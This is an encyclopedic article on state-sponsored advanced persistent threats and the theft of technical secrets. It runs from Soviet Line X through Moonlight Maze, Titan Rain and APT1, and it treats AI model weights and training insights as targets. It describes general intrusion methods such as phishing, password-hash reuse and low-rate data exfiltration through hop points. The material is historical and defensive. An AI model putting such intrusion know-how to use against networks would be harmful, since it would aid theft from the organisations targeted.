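# Advanced persistent threats and the state-sponsored theft of technical secrets

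## What an advanced persistent threat is

An advanced persistent threat (APT) is a skilled, well-funded group, usually working for a state, that breaks into chosen computer networks and pursues the same targets for months or years. Most APTs are spies, and while some of what they steal is political, such as diplomatic mail, much of it is technical, including designs, program code and keys that cost the owner a great deal to create and that a rival would rather not pay to recreate. Developers of frontier AI models (models that match or exceed the most capable of their time) now hold secrets worth the same effort, and the record of earlier thefts is the obvious guide to how someone might try to steal them.

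### Origin and meaning of the term

The US Air Force coined the phrase "advanced persistent threat" to get around its own secrecy rules. In the early 2000s the American military noticed intrusions that were far better organised than the vandalism and petty crime it was used to. It traced them to the Chinese government and gave them a classified code name, Titan Rain. The Air Force therefore could not discuss them with its contractors, many of whose staff had no clearance. Greg Rattray, a colonel who ran operations at the service's information warfare centre, recalled in CyberWire's *APT (noun)* that he made up the phrase for an unclassified briefing to those companies' security chiefs. Sources differ slightly on the date. TaoSecurity's *What Is APT and What Does It Want?* (2010) puts it around 2006, but Rattray's own message, reproduced in *Greg Rattray Invented the Term Advanced Persistent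 Threat* (Bejtlich, 2020), gives 2007.

The term first meant only Chinese state hackers. It soon came to include other states' spies, and later some writers stretched it to criminals who stay in a network for a long time. CyberWire now advises people to avoid it, and a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security news site, complained that vendors and the media had made it a marketing buzzword.

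The term has a stricter meaning in Special Publication 800-39 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's glossary entry for *advanced persistent threat* gives the full wording. "Advanced" means that the adversary has enough expertise and resources to open several routes of attack, including physical ones and deception. A group may therefore hack its way in, plant a device, or recruit an insider, meaning a person with authorised access who takes secrets or helps someone else take them. The group doesn't need exotic technology, and an article in the magazine ;login: (2011) attributed the sophistication of these attacks to the adversary's logistics and organisation. That fits the many cases where a capable group got in with an ordinary trick.

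NIST's three numbered requirements all explain "persistent". The adversary pursues its objectives repeatedly over an extended period, adapts when defenders resist, and is determined to maintain whatever level of contact its objectives need. This changes what counts as good security. A thief who wants any thousand credit card numbers will move on to an easier victim, so being better protected than most is enough. Schneier on Security's *Advanced Persistent Threat (APT)* points out that an APT wants a particular victim, so only the absolute level of protection matters.

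NIST describes the "threat" by the attacker's purposes, which are to copy information out, undermine a mission or an organisation, or get into position to do either later. The definition does not mention states, which dominate the field, presumably because few others can pay for years of work against a single target.

### Groups, campaigns and names

An APT is a group of people. *APT1* (2013), a report by Mandiant, an American company that investigates breaches, defines a threat group as intruders who work together to penetrate networks of interest. A campaign is a series of intrusions that analysts link by recurring details, such as a server address, a piece of malicious software or a habit of phrasing. One group can run several campaigns, and a campaign can last for years.

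Analysts see only the traces, though, and each security company has to infer the people from the machines it has examined. Under TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework*, analysts first cluster related activity, then give the clusters temporary names, and only later identify a named group. A competitor with different customers may group the same activity differently, and will certainly have its own naming scheme. Mandiant used the name APT1 for a group it identified as Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. Other companies called it "Comment Crew" because its early malware received commands hidden in the comments of web pages. A group's name is a hypothesis about which intrusions belong together, so two companies' names for "the same" group may refer to overlapping but not identical sets of intrusions.

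### The stages of an intrusion

The best-known model of an intrusion comes from three analysts at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) borrowed the military phrase "kill chain" for a sequence of seven stages: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. The first six come before the intruder has touched anything of value, because the analysts wanted defenders to act early. Mandiant's "attack lifecycle" is fairly compatible with this model, but most of its stages cover what happens after the break-in, and they can repeat.

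The attacker first researches the target, using conference proceedings and mailing lists to find people's names and a subject they would expect to receive email about. Hardly any of this research touches the victim's network, so a defender can see at most an odd pattern of visits to a public website. The attacker then prepares a malicious file on machines that defenders can't monitor. Evidence of both steps can surface later. In March 2009, Lockheed's analysts took apart a malicious email attachment and found an exact copy of a form from an aeronautics institute's website, which showed where the attackers had done some of their research.

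The next stage is initial access, when the attacker gains a first foothold in the network. The attacker can get in through a person who opens a malicious file, a software flaw, a working login, or a supplier the victim trusts (a supply-chain attack). Between 2004 and 2010, Lockheed mostly saw attackers use email attachments, websites and USB devices. Mandiant found that when one recipient replied to an APT1 email doubting that it was genuine, someone answered within twenty minutes, "It's legit." Software flaws have become more important since then. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which covers criminals as well as spies, they were the most common way in for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions. Wary staff, mail filters and prompt patching can help keep attackers out, but patching doesn't help against a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know of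 or has not fixed.

To keep access to the machine, the intruder installs a backdoor, a program that accepts commands from a server outside the network. The backdoor usually starts the connection itself, because firewalls are better at blocking incoming connections from outsiders than outgoing connections from infected machines. This outgoing traffic gives defenders one of their better chances to detect the intruder, so the backdoor's programmers often try to disguise it. Some of APT1's backdoors imitated instant messaging or calendar traffic, and many encrypted what they sent.

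The first machine an intruder compromises rarely holds what they came for. To reach others, the intruder needs credentials, which are the passwords, keys or tokens that prove a user's or machine's identity. Computers generally store a password as a hash, a number calculated from the password that is hard to reverse. An intruder who copies the hashes can guess passwords until one produces a matching hash, and on some systems can log in with the hash alone. Monitoring software on the machine may detect the copying. After that, the intruder is much harder to detect, because lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised machine to others in the same network, looks like ordinary administration. Lockheed nearly missed an intruder with valid credentials in 2011. "We thought at first it was a new person in the department," its director of cybersecurity said in Dark Reading's *How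 Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013). At this stage defenders rely mostly on audit logs, which may show an account doing things its owner never does, and on decoy systems that no legitimate user has reason to open.

Exfiltration is copying data out of the network. Intruders search file and mail servers, pack what they want into password-protected compressed archives, and send these out through a file-transfer service or the backdoor they already have. The password keeps defenders from reading the contents, but large archives in unusual places or an unusual volume of outgoing data can still reveal the theft.

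APT groups usually want to keep stealing from a target, so they arrange ways to return. They install several different backdoors around a network and keep stolen remote-access logins in reserve, so removing one of these does not remove the intruder. One APT1 operator returned to a machine once a week for four weeks, each time taking only the past week's email. Long-term intruders now often base themselves in edge devices, the equipment at a network's border, where standard monitoring is typically absent (Mandiant, 2026). The median dwell time, the interval between entry and discovery, was 14 days across all the intrusions in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, but 122 days for espionage. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, states that most APTs persist for years before discovery. The figures are not strictly comparable, and Mandiant's exclude intrusions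 that nobody has yet found.

Hutchins and colleagues concluded from their chain that a defender can stop an attack by breaking any one stage, since the attacker has to complete them all. A persistent attacker who reuses tools also gives the defender something to recognise. Their evidence was three emails sent to Lockheed in March 2009. The first two, on 3 and 4 March, carried PDF files that exploited a flaw Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. The third, on 23 March, carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a true zero-day. It came from a new sender, went to new recipients, and was about celebrities without make-up. Lockheed's analysts caught it too, because the sender had connected through the same internet address as on 4 March and the file carried the same backdoor, which contacted the same server.

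The argument is good but limited. Replacing every tool and server for each attempt is expensive, so attackers do reuse some of them. But the evidence is one case, which the defenders themselves selected, at a company that already had records of the group's habits. An organisation facing its first serious attacker has no such records. An intruder with a valid password also skips most of the stages at which Lockheed's analysts looked for attackers.

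### How attribution works

Attribution is the judgement, made with a stated confidence, of who carried out an intrusion and for whom. Analysts have to work out which intrusions belong together, who was at the keyboard, and which government, if any, backed that person. The evidence gets weaker with each of these questions. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that naming the party ultimately responsible is also largely a legal and political matter.

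According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, American government investigators start with the attackers' techniques and malware, look for the infrastructure behind them (the servers, internet addresses and domain names the attackers used), and combine this with analysis of why anyone would target that particular victim. Malware can also contain traces of the people who wrote it. In two samples of an APT1 backdoor, compiled two and a half years apart, Mandiant found the names of the folders in which a programmer had built them. The word "work" appeared repeatedly, with dates going back to 2008, which suggested that building the malware was someone's job. Login times are another clue if operators are active during office hours in one time zone and absent on its public holidays. Operators also make revealing mistakes, as when one APT1 operator gave a Shanghai phone number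 while registering email accounts for use in attacks.

Intelligence services can add intercepted communications and human sources, which may show who gave the orders when malware cannot. Outsiders seldom see that material.

Rarer traces are better evidence of who carried out an attack. A hacking tool that anyone can download is almost useless for identifying who used it. A custom backdoor that nobody has seen elsewhere is much stronger evidence, though Mandiant considers even that generally insufficient alone. Groups share malware and sometimes people, and two unrelated groups can break into the same computer, so an investigator has to work out which group left which traces. TrendAI tells its analysts to expect attackers to plant misleading evidence and imitate other groups, and to give more weight to patterns that last across campaigns than to details an attacker can change quickly. Login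 hours and language settings look especially easy to fake.

*Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a paper from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some government attributions mentioned evidence and that states said how confident they were in just a few instances. A government may know more than it publishes, but readers have to take an accusation without evidence on trust. They have more reason to trust it when someone with separate sources has reached the same conclusion.

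### Four kinds of technical secret

A thief who steals a secret still has to turn it into a working product. This step, called absorption, usually takes the thief's own skills, tools and time. How much it takes depends on the kind of secret, and it helps to distinguish four kinds.

Stolen designs and know-how require the most from a thief. Drawings and test results for a rocket engine are of little use without engineers who understand them, suitable materials and a factory, and the original builders never wrote down some of what they knew. Source code, the text programmers write to build software, requires less. Competent programmers can start searching it for flaws immediately, but developing it into their own product takes longer. Keys, such as the secret numbers behind a login system, require only access to the system they unlock, but the owner can replace them after learning of the theft.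 Finished software that works once copied requires only a suitable computer, and the owner cannot take the copy back.

Model weights, the learned numbers that hold an AI model's abilities, come close to this last kind. According to RAND, a thief would still need only computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, the structure the numbers fit into. In 2024, RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words, while training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million. Serving a frontier model to many users would still take a lot of hardware. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND assumed that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice than copying a document.

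Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to train and run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) counts among them methods for designing and training a model, improving it after its main training, and running it efficiently. These belong with designs and know-how, although many also exist as source code. A stolen training method is worth little without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out, but to someone who has all three it may be worth more than any single model, since it can improve every model they train afterwards. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months.

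Insights are also harder to secure. A terabyte file of model weights can sit on a few guarded servers, whereas a training trick may exist in code, documents and the heads of everyone who worked on it, and some tricks are short enough to pass on in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that access to a model's weights can expose some of the techniques used to make it, so guarding the insights separately does not fully protect them if the weights are stolen.

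## Recruited agents and the first network intrusions, 1970s to 2005

The Soviet Union was stealing Western technology on a large scale before there were many networks to break into. It relied mostly on recruited employees, spies under diplomatic or trade cover, visiting scientists and crooked dealers. Intruders began doing some of this work over networks in the 1980s, and for the next twenty years investigators could rarely prove who had sent them.

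### The Soviet shopping lists

A Soviet weapons designer who wanted a Western document or machine could request it. Requests from the design bureaus of twelve defence industries went to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), a small group of ministers and top executives who oversaw all Soviet weapons development. The commission turned them into lists of "requirements", set aside money for each, and assigned them to collecting agencies. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), a public paper from the US Office of the Secretary of Defense, gives this account, drawing on information the American and allied governments had obtained directly. The paper names no author, but the CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's deputy director for intelligence, told a recipient in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the paper's "graphics and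 style" might look familiar.

The requirements were specific. Under one from the mid-1970s, the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, was to get technical documentation on several models of the IBM 370 mainframe, and operating system data no older than 1974, from IBM. Some requirements named the person who had the material. Three ministries jointly requested memory components for a cruise missile's computer, and the commission gave that request its top priority. The commission valued documents on the American space shuttle's control system at more than 50,000 rubles (about $140,000) and research on US missile defence at more than 200,000. It set aside about half a billion rubles a year for these purchases (roughly $1.4 billion by the Americans' valuation).

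Within the KGB, Directorate T collected technical secrets. It had about 1,000 officers, and the nearly 300 who worked abroad made up Line X. Most had scientific training, and they typically posed as science attachés or trade officials. Gus Weiss, an economist who worked on technology policy for the US National Security Council, wrote in *Duping the Soviets* (1996) that the Soviet leadership created the directorate in 1970 because Soviet industry was falling behind. The GRU, Soviet military intelligence, had about 1,500 officers abroad and expected all of them to collect technical secrets. It probably filled two to ten times as many requirements as the KGB for the ministries that built missiles, nuclear weapons, radars and communications equipment.

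East European services helped the Soviets, and may have had more success than them against American defence companies, partly because people thought them less of a threat. Poland's service recruited William Bell, a radar specialist at Hughes Aircraft, and James Harper, an electronics engineer. Harper got dozens of documents on missile defence through his girlfriend, later his wife, who had access to them at a Californian contractor. Manfred Rotsch, who headed the planning department of a West German aircraft maker, spied for the KGB from 1967 to 1984.

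About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that the Soviets acquired each year were unclassified, and many came from conferences, public databases and NASA. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes a state committee that tried to buy technology legally first and turned to the intelligence services when that failed. The Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70% of all the requirements that the programme fulfilled, but about 90% of the small share that the Soviets rated most significant.

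A second programme bought large amounts of factory equipment, often illegally, through dealers who falsified licences and hid behind front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German, once had more than 75 such companies. In late 1983 he tried to ship seven advanced American computers to the Soviet Union, but Sweden and West Germany seized much of the equipment on the way.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that the commission issued more than 3,500 requirements a year in the early 1980s and met about a third of them. Soviet officials credited the programme with large savings, including five years of work on a fighter radar, though managers had a motive to inflate such figures. The system left little to the spies' judgement. The engineers who would have to use the material chose it, so the spies were less likely to bring back secrets that nobody could use.

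### The Farewell documents

In the early 1970s, Weiss and a few colleagues in Washington suspected that such a plan existed, but they had only anecdotes. A Soviet guest at Boeing had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. The heads of the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit one small watch company. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm, which left the Defense Department no time to object. When Weiss's group asked the intelligence agencies to investigate, the replies included "no evidence" and "no sources".

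The evidence came from a Soviet insider, Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a 53-year-old engineer whose job was to evaluate what Directorate T had collected. In 1981 he began working for French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell, and he photographed about 4,000 KGB documents. Weiss attributed his motive to ideology, but it may have been more personal. Oleson (2024) notes in *Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov's French contact, who had ties to the French counterespionage service, had once helped him hide an incident in Paris from Soviet officials.

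The documents listed the Soviet organisations involved and summarised what they had obtained and still wanted. They named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained more than 100 leads on people those officers had recruited. Weiss concluded from them that Line X had filled two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements. That is about twice the rate in the 1985 paper, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The paper counted the requirements that all the collectors satisfied in a single year, while unmet requests stayed on the list.

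President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in July 1981. The CIA later briefed NATO governments, which expelled or exposed about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. Weiss wrote that Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. The Soviets executed Vetrov in 1983, before most of this happened. He had stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park, and the investigation uncovered his spying.

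### The disputed sabotage

In January 1982 Weiss also proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States use the lists to supply Line X with items it was looking for, altered to look genuine but fail later. He thought the plan would succeed even if a double agent betrayed it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. By his account, Casey agreed and American companies helped. Doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, a gas pipeline received flawed turbines, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

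A column in the Taipei Times (2004) went much further, crediting the campaign with "a huge explosion in Siberia". The explosion is the most disputed part of the story. Weiss, who devised the plan, mentioned the turbines but no explosion in his own article eight years earlier. That omission would be odd unless the explosion was still secret or had not happened.

The rest is plausible but hard to check. A deception programme probably existed, but how much harm it did is unknown. American officials had tampered with shipments before. The Commerce Department once intercepted an embargoed computer on its way to a Soviet front company and filled the container with sandbags. But the main evidence for damage inside the Soviet Union is the word of Weiss, who proposed the operation. He also wrote that the Soviets never detected it. If so, their records would show only equipment failures, which would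 be hard to tell apart from the usual reliability problems of Soviet computers. The American accounts of the Soviet space shuttle are also hard to reconcile. Weiss cited it as a successful deception, writing that it was a rejected NASA design, but according to the 1985 paper, NASA documents had saved the Soviets years of work on it.

### The intruder at Berkeley

In August 1986, the accounts for a computer at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California were off by 75 cents, according to Sam Sifton's *Hunt the hacker*, or a few seconds of computer time, according to the podcast Malicious Life. The laboratory gave the problem to Clifford Stoll, an astronomer two days into a job managing its computers. He traced the error to a new account with no billing address (Stoll, 1988, *Stalking the Wily Hacker*). Soon afterwards, a government computer security centre complained that someone at the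 laboratory had tried to break into one of its machines.

Stoll's group deleted the account, but the intruder still had access, now with a system manager's privileges. They decided to let him stay so they could watch him. They attached printers and recorders to the incoming lines, where he could not detect them, and captured every keystroke. He read the laboratory's email, so they discussed him only by telephone and planted a few false messages to reassure him.

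The laboratory did no classified research, and he mostly used it to reach military computers. Over ten months, Stoll's group saw him try about 450 machines and get into more than 30. He tried common account names with default or obvious passwords, which let him into about 5% of the 220 machines that were available when he tried them. That is only about eleven machines, so he presumably got into most of the others with stolen passwords, which he often found in files and old emails. He also copied files of encrypted passwords and tested dictionary words against them on his own computer, and he exploited flaws that others had already documented. Stoll thought him competent and patient but no "brilliant wizard". The intruder once created an account and waited six months before using it.

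Few of his targets noticed, and only five sites contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. He searched for terms such as "nuclear" and "sdi" (the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme) but found little that was not already public. The most sensitive items Stoll described were unclassified abstracts of US Army plans for nuclear, biological and chemical warfare in central Europe.

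Finding him was harder than watching him. The trail led from a telephone line in Oakland to a defence contractor in Virginia, whose modems he was using to call computers across the United States at the contractor's expense. When the contractor shut him out, he came in by another route, which was traced back through universities in Bremen and Karlsruhe to a third German city. The trace stopped there because telephone technicians needed a long call to identify a single line, and his connections rarely lasted more than a few minutes.

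Stoll's group therefore invented memos for him to read about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, filled them with official jargon, and hid them on an obscure machine. Only the files' owner and a system manager could open them, so anyone else who did had stolen their privileges, and an alarm would report it. The intruder found the files and spent more than an hour on them while the technicians completed the trace. The decoys also included a mailing list and an offer from a fictitious secretary to mail further documents. A few months later someone in the United States wrote to that secretary to ask for classified information, so the intruder in Germany had evidently passed on what he read.

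This is an early and unusually well-documented use of decoys as a defence. The decoys kept the intruder connected, showed what he was looking for, and produced evidence that he was not working alone. Stoll suggested that defenders could also plant decoy files on several subjects and sort intruders by which ones they opened, though he warned against using the method indiscriminately. The method depended on considerable prior work, since the group was already watching the intruder and knew which words he searched for. The group also had to leave the laboratory open to someone who was using it to attack others. When he came near sensitive files elsewhere, they put noise on the line to imitate a bad connection.

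In 1988 Stoll would not say whether the hacking was espionage, only that someone had taken the opportunity to try. By the time his book *The Cuckoo's Egg* came out in 1989, he could tell how the hacker had sold stolen files to the KGB, as Westword's *Red Alert* recounts. Spyscape's *Cyber-Sleuth Cliff Stoll* describes a spy ring. Unlike a Line X officer, the man Stoll watched seems to have searched whatever military computers he could reach, and judging by the printouts, the KGB got rather little for its money.

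### Moonlight Maze

On the night of 7 October 1996, someone took over a computer in the robotics laboratory of the Colorado School of Mines and used it for ten hours to probe more than 1,300 sites, including those of NASA, the US Navy and the Air Force. The administrator who cleaned up the computer blamed a clever student. Years later Thomas Rid, a professor of war studies at King's College London, found a Navy document that listed the incident as the earliest in the series of intrusions American investigators called Moonlight Maze.

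Over the next two years the intruders broke into computers at a Navy command centre in Maryland, six other naval sites and several federal agencies. They often connected through university computers, from which a connection to a government network looked normal. In 1998 the FBI and the Pentagon formed a joint task force, which grew to more than a hundred agents. When the agents found that the intruders were also using a public library's computer in Colorado as a relay, they left it running and recorded the traffic, much as Stoll had done.

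Accounts differ on how much the intruders took. Westword, which drew on Rid's research, cites an internal report that a printout would have stood as high as the Washington Monument. Securelist, the research site of the Russian security company Kaspersky, gives three times that height. A London newspaper reported in 1999 that the material might include weapons guidance systems and naval intelligence codes. In a news report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News, Michael Vatis of the FBI more cautiously described it as unclassified but sensitive information about "defense technical research matters". When Newsweek published *'We're In The Middle Of A Cyerwar'* in 1999, it was still unclear whether the intruders had also reached classified networks. "We're not certain where they went," said Curt Weldon, a congressman who had held secret hearings on the case.

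The evidence of Russian involvement was circumstantial but fairly good. Investigators had traced several attacks to internet providers in Moscow. Rachel Chalmers reported that the intrusions seemed to come from the Russian Academy of Sciences and took place only during Moscow business hours. The intruders were also active on 25 December 1998 but silent on 7 and 8 January, around Orthodox Christmas. The task force knew that someone could have faked these signs. In April 1999 seven of its members flew to Moscow, where they learned that one of the providers also served the Russian government. Their hosts then took them sightseeing instead of taking them to the other providers.

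In public, Vatis said only that the intrusions "appear to originate in Russia". Russia's foreign intelligence service replied that this did not prove a Kremlin spy ring, according to *Russia Spies? 'We Know Nothing'* (1999). OODA Loop's *National Infrastructure Protection Week?* quotes another Russian official asking whether anyone thought the special services "so stupid as to engage in such activities directly from Moscow". The argument is weaker than it sounds, because the intruders had taken steps to hide behind relays in other countries. In November 1999 a National Security Agency official complained in Reuters' *Moscow Said To Withhold Full Help On Cyber-Blitz* (1999) that the Russians had not been forthcoming. The Americans did not yet know whether the intruders had left back doors.

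New evidence turned up almost two decades later from one of the relays, a server in Britain called HRTest. Its administrator, David Hedges, had worked with the London police and the FBI to record everything the intruders did on it for about six months, until the intruders abandoned it after the first press reports in March 1999. Rid and his colleagues found Hedges through a redaction error in an FBI document. He still had the working server under his desk.

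The 2017 study that resulted, Securelist's *Penquin's Moonlit Maze*, shows that the attackers were learning as they worked. They logged in to each victim's system by hand, ran scripts to collect files, and relied heavily on freely available tools, which they improved by trial and error. In more than a dozen cases they installed a program to record all activity on a machine, then attacked others from the same machine, so the program recorded their own activity too. They copied these recordings to HRTest with the other stolen data.

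The researchers wanted to know whether the Moonlight Maze intruders had become Turla, a Russian-speaking espionage group that was still active. Most of Turla's tools ran on Windows, while Moonlight Maze had used Unix systems. But Turla also had a rare Linux backdoor, Penquin. It used Penquin in attacks between 2011 and 2016, although the code was compiled for versions of Linux from 1999. Penquin descended from LOKI2, a late-1990s program for hiding communications in ordinary network traffic. LOKI2 was among the tools on HRTest, and some of the intruders' other habits reappeared in Penquin.

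That makes the link plausible but does not prove it. Anyone could download LOKI2, and the server's records end at about the time development of Penquin began. The researchers called their case circumstantial and said a firm conclusion would be premature. To fill the gap in the evidence, they would need the tools that the Moonlight Maze intruders switched to after 1999, and nobody had provided them.

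### Titan Rain

Shawn Carpenter was a security analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs American nuclear weapons. In September 2003 he helped investigate a break-in at Lockheed Martin, and a few months later Sandia suffered a very similar break-in. Time's *The Invasion of the Chinese Cyberspies* (2005) describes how he tracked the intruders himself from home at night and found that they were working through military bases, defence contractors and aerospace companies.

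The intruders took 10 to 30 minutes to pack up as many files as they could in a hidden part of a hard drive, send them to relay machines in South Korea, Hong Kong or Taiwan, erase their traces and leave a way back in. "They never hit a wrong key," Carpenter said. He followed the files to three routers in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong and secretly altered the main one to email him whenever the group connected to the internet. The router sent nearly 23,000 messages in two weeks. He estimated that each router served six to ten workstations, staffed around the clock.

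On one relay, Carpenter found hundreds of stolen drawings for NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, detailing its propulsion, solar panels and fuel tanks. From Redstone Arsenal, home of the Army's aviation and missile command, the intruders had copied specifications for Army helicopters' mission-planning system and flight-planning software that the Army and Air Force used. None of the known files were classified, but many were subject to export controls.

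Carpenter took his findings to Army intelligence and then to the FBI, although it was illegal for an American to break into foreign computers, as he had done. Sandia fired him, and the FBI investigated him while accepting his help. Official investigators needed high-level approval to do the same, which partly explains why so much of the public evidence comes from a man working alone.

Carpenter's evidence located the hackers' first connection point but did not show who employed them. The FBI was investigating whether the Chinese government was responsible, but officials who spoke to Time in 2005 said they did not yet know whether the hackers worked for the state, for a company or for themselves. Outsiders often hijacked poorly defended Chinese computers, so an attack that appeared to come from China might have started elsewhere. Carpenter and an analyst at a defence contractor who had studied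 the group since 2003 both believed that it worked for the state, mainly because it was so well organised and had kept going for so long. China called the charges "totally groundless". Time's *Inside the Chinese Hack Attack* (2005) reported that American officials also could not tell whether the hackers wanted industrial information or were testing how easily they could enter military systems.

### Who seemed to be at risk by 2005

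American officials had for years mentioned civilian companies as possible targets, but seldom as the main ones. The 1985 paper ranked the hundred largest US defence contractors by how often the Soviets sought their technology, and nine of the top ten were aerospace firms. At a US Senate hearing in October 1999, Vatis warned that foreign states were using networks to steal secrets for their own industries, but he considered attacks on power grids, telephone networks and banks the main threat. He thought companies worried most about their own disgruntled staff. In a recent survey by the FBI and the Computer Security Institute, 55% of respondents had reported trouble with insiders.

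Stoll had expected a data thief to do better in the commercial world. He wrote in 1988 that the armed forces at least tried to keep their data from leaking, whereas businesses were more concerned that nobody altered theirs. His own laboratory had neglected security because its research was public and it assumed that nobody would be interested.

Titan Rain did little to change official priorities. In a November 2003 alert, which Time linked to the same group, the Pentagon warned that an unknown adversary had taken control of hundreds of Defense Department computers and might be able to shut them down. David Szady, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, spoke to Time about theft, but he too had the military in mind. He asked why the Chinese would spend longer developing something they could have within five years by stealing it. Apart from the World Bank, the victims Time named were military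 bases, the space agency, a nuclear weapons laboratory and a defence contractor.

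## Bulk copying of company and defence designs, 2005 to 2014

Between 2006 and early 2013, the Chinese group APT1 stole from at least 141 organisations in 20 industries. Some were aerospace and satellite companies, the kind American officials had worried about since the Cold War, but others worked in food, metals, chemicals or legal services. Mandiant's February 2013 report on APT1 is probably still the best public account of how state hackers copied industrial secrets in bulk.

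APT1 took system designs, test results, parts lists and descriptions of manufacturing processes, along with price lists, negotiating positions and senior managers' email. In January 2011 it broke into the networks of at least 17 new victims in ten industries, presumably while still stealing from older ones.

### How APT1 got in and stayed

APT1 usually got in by email. An operator would open a free webmail account in the name of someone the recipient knew, such as a colleague or the company's lawyer, and send a message with a malicious file or a link to one. In April 2012 staff at Mandiant received such a message, apparently from their chief executive, about a press release, but none of them clicked on the link. Other files were named to suit the target, for example after an aviation symposium, an oilfield forecast or an updated list of office contacts. Some were programs disguised as PDF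 documents, with 119 spaces in the file name to hide the real extension.

Opening the file installed a small backdoor that could do little more than fetch and run other programs. The operators could then add a fuller backdoor that recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and copied files. Mandiant counted 42 families of backdoors that it believed were not publicly available. APT1's programmers kept releasing new versions of one type for more than six years.

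The rest of the work was much less specialised. The operators collected passwords mainly with tools that anyone could download, and explored the network with commands built into Windows. On at least four victims' networks they ran the same short script, which saved a list of accounts, computers and connections to a text file. Mandiant wrote that at these stages APT1 did not differ much from other intruders.

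Stolen passwords also made it easy for APT1 to return. Where a company's VPN, the service that lets staff connect from outside, required only a username and password, APT1 logged in as an employee. It kept its access for an average of 356 days, and in the longest case for 1,764 days (four years and ten months). It was not active every day, but in the vast majority of cases it kept stealing for as long as it had access.

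The 356-day average covers only 91 of the 141 victims. The true average was probably longer, because intrusions at some of the other 50 were still going on, and for many victims the earliest traces had disappeared before anyone looked for them.

### The rate of the largest theft

The largest theft that Mandiant reported from a single organisation was 6.5 terabytes of compressed data over ten months, an average of about 21 gigabytes a day, or 250 kilobytes a second. APT1 often split its archives before sending them. One script split them into 200-megabyte pieces, and at this average rate one piece would have left the network every 13 or 14 minutes.

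A flow of 2 megabits a second would take up 0.2% of a one-gigabit connection, too little to slow anyone's work or alert an administrator who checked only whether the connection was filling up. APT1 mostly worked through "hop points", usually computers it had hijacked from uninvolved owners, so the often encrypted data might appear to be going to an ordinary business in the United States. After a transfer the operators deleted the archives, and normal use of the disk usually overwrote what remained. Mandiant found that the victims' existing monitoring rarely recorded the theft.

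APT1 visited its victims periodically, so the data presumably left in bursts well above the average of 250 kilobytes a second. Even at the average rate, 21 gigabytes a day from one file server to an unfamiliar address should stand out to someone who compares each machine's outgoing traffic with its past traffic. The theft was easy to miss mainly because companies were not making that comparison, or not keeping the records needed for it.

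### How complete the count was

Mandiant learned of these victims by investigating breaches and by watching APT1's operators at work on some of their hop points. It counted only organisations where it had directly confirmed the group's activity, and thought they were a small fraction of the total. The number of new victims it knew of rose each year, but it warned that this might only reflect its own growth and its customers' greater awareness.

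Of the 141 victims, 115 were in the United States, and all but two worked mainly in English. Mandiant took this as a sign of what the group's operators had been told to target. That may be right, but an American security company would tend to find American victims anyway.

The total volume stolen is less certain than the number of victims. The report's summary states as fact that APT1 stole hundreds of terabytes, but the body calls this likely and infers it from the number of victims and the size of the largest theft. Even 200 terabytes would average 1.4 terabytes per known victim. Some victims also chose to spend money on restoring security rather than on finding out what they had lost.

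Mandiant had no direct evidence of who received the files. Its best example of a possible benefit to China came from a wholesale company that APT1 broke into in 2008. Over two and a half years, the group repeatedly read the email of executives, including the chief executive and the top lawyer. During that time, the press reported that China had negotiated a double-digit percentage cut in the price of one of the company's main commodities. Mandiant conceded that this might be a coincidence.

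### The evidence for Unit 61398

In 2010 Mandiant wrote that the Chinese government might be authorising such intrusions, but that nobody could determine how far it was involved. In 2013 Mandiant named a unit of the Chinese army.

The evidence that the operators were in Shanghai is strong. They controlled many of their hop points with Microsoft's Remote Desktop, which transmits the keyboard setting of the user's own computer. Over two years Mandiant recorded 1,905 of these logins, from 832 internet addresses. All but 15 of the addresses were Chinese, mostly in Shanghai, and 97% of the sessions used a keyboard setting for simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China. The operators also used a program that relayed traffic from victims to their own machines, and they had to enter the destination address to set it up. Of the 614 different addresses they entered, 613 belonged to the same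 few Shanghai networks. Someone could fake all this, but they would have had to do it for years without a mistake, in places where they did not expect anyone to be watching.

Some operators were also careless about their identities. China blocks Facebook and Twitter, so the hackers found it easiest to reach them through their own hop points, which exposed their accounts. One programmer signed his malware "UglyGorilla". In January 2004 someone using the same name had asked on a Chinese military website whether China had "cyber troops". That October he registered hugesoft.org, the earliest domain that Mandiant connected with APT1.

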